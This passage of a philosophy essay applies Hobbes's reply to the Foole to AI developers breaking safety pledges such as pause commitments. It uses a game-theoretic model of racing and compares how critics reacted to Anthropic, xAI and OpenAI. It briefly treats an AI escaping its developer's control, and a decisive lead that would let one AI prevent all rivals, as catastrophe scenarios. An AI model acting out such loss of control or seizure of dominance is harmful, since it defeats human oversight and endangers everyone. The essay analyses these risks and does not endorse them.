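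Hobbes's first answer is that a rebel should not expect to succeed. The AI race gives this answer some support. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) observes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of the year, and imagines a future in which the leader's two main rivals are only a month behind. Yeni Şafak reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long, and that freely downloadable models trail the best ones by about four months. A developer would also have to overcome governments, which have armies. Hobbes says in chapter 15 that people who think themselves wise hardly ever win when they fight people who do not think themselves wise.

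Poor odds do not always make a gamble unreasonable, though. A one in five chance of winning 100 is worth more than a certain 10. Hobbes also needs the cost of failure to be high, and the essay on the AI race has a simple model of this. Suppose that winning the race is worth W to a developer, that losing it costs the same amount, and that the winner loses control of its AI with probability q, which costs everyone D. If nobody builds the AI, everyone gets 0. A developer that builds it while its rival holds back gets (1 − q)W − qD on average. It therefore does better to hold back too when:

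q > W/(W + D)

If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a developer that secretly broke an agreement to pause would be acting against its own interests whenever the danger was above 10%, even if nobody ever caught it. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more. Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast isn't clearly good even for selfish people.

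This is a better answer to a secret cheat than Hobbes's own, because hiding a breach from its partners does not protect a developer from its own AI. But this answer has two important limits.

In the model, a developer has no reason to pause if its rival is racing, because the danger of catastrophe exists anyway and pausing would give up its chance of winning. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side does best by cooperating if it is confident that the other will. Moehler thinks it is also the best model of Hobbes's state of nature. So the argument gives a developer reason not to cheat on a pause that others are keeping, but it cannot show that Anthropic should have kept its pledge to pause alone.

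The threshold also depends on how much someone wants to win. A commenter on the essay points out that for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. If he values winning as much as he fears a catastrophe, the threshold rises to 50%, and he may think the gamble worthwhile.

Hobbes's second answer is that a usurper teaches others to overthrow him in the same way. This applies well to a developer with a lead of one to four months, because its rivals can soon catch up and copy whatever it did to get ahead. But it fails if the lead is decisive. Hobbes's usurper still has to sleep, and even his weakest subject could kill him. If a developer's AI could stop anyone else from ever building a competitor, nobody could follow the developer's example. Hobbes has no answer to that case, though nobody knows whether such a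 lead is possible.

### Is it safer to break a promise quietly?

Hobbes has another defence if, as Hoekstra reads him, he was answering only the explicit Foole, who announces his opinion. A developer that prospers after quietly breaking a promise would then not be a counterexample. On this reading, we would also expect partners to treat a developer worse if it openly explains why it is dropping a pledge.

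To some extent they have. Anthropic explained its reasons at length when it dropped its pause pledge, and even a hostile essay, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, grants that the company "did not hide this". *The MisAnthropic Statement* still included the weakened pledges among its complaints. When xAI missed the deadline for its safety framework without explanation, The Midas Project complained, but few others seem to have reacted. Investors stayed with both companies.

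The two cases are not very alike, since Anthropic's pledge was much better known and its critics had expected more of it. It is fairer to compare two of Anthropic's own changes. The 2025 footnote about reckless rivals, which Anthropic left out of its changelog, seems to have caused far less trouble than the public announcement in February 2026, though it was a smaller change.

However, OpenAI kept quiet and still faced resignations and a partial boycott over its Superalignment team. Some of the team's researchers had relied on the promise of computing power, while few people had relied on xAI's deadline in the same way. This fits Hobbes's argument fairly well, since the people who reacted most strongly had needed OpenAI to keep its word.

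It would also be unfair to call Anthropic an explicit Foole without qualification. The Foole thinks it reasonable to deceive people who help him, whereas Anthropic announced, before the time came to keep its pledge, that it would no longer do so. If critics still direct most of their anger at developers that announce such changes, other developers will have a good reason to disclose theirs less openly, such as in footnotes.
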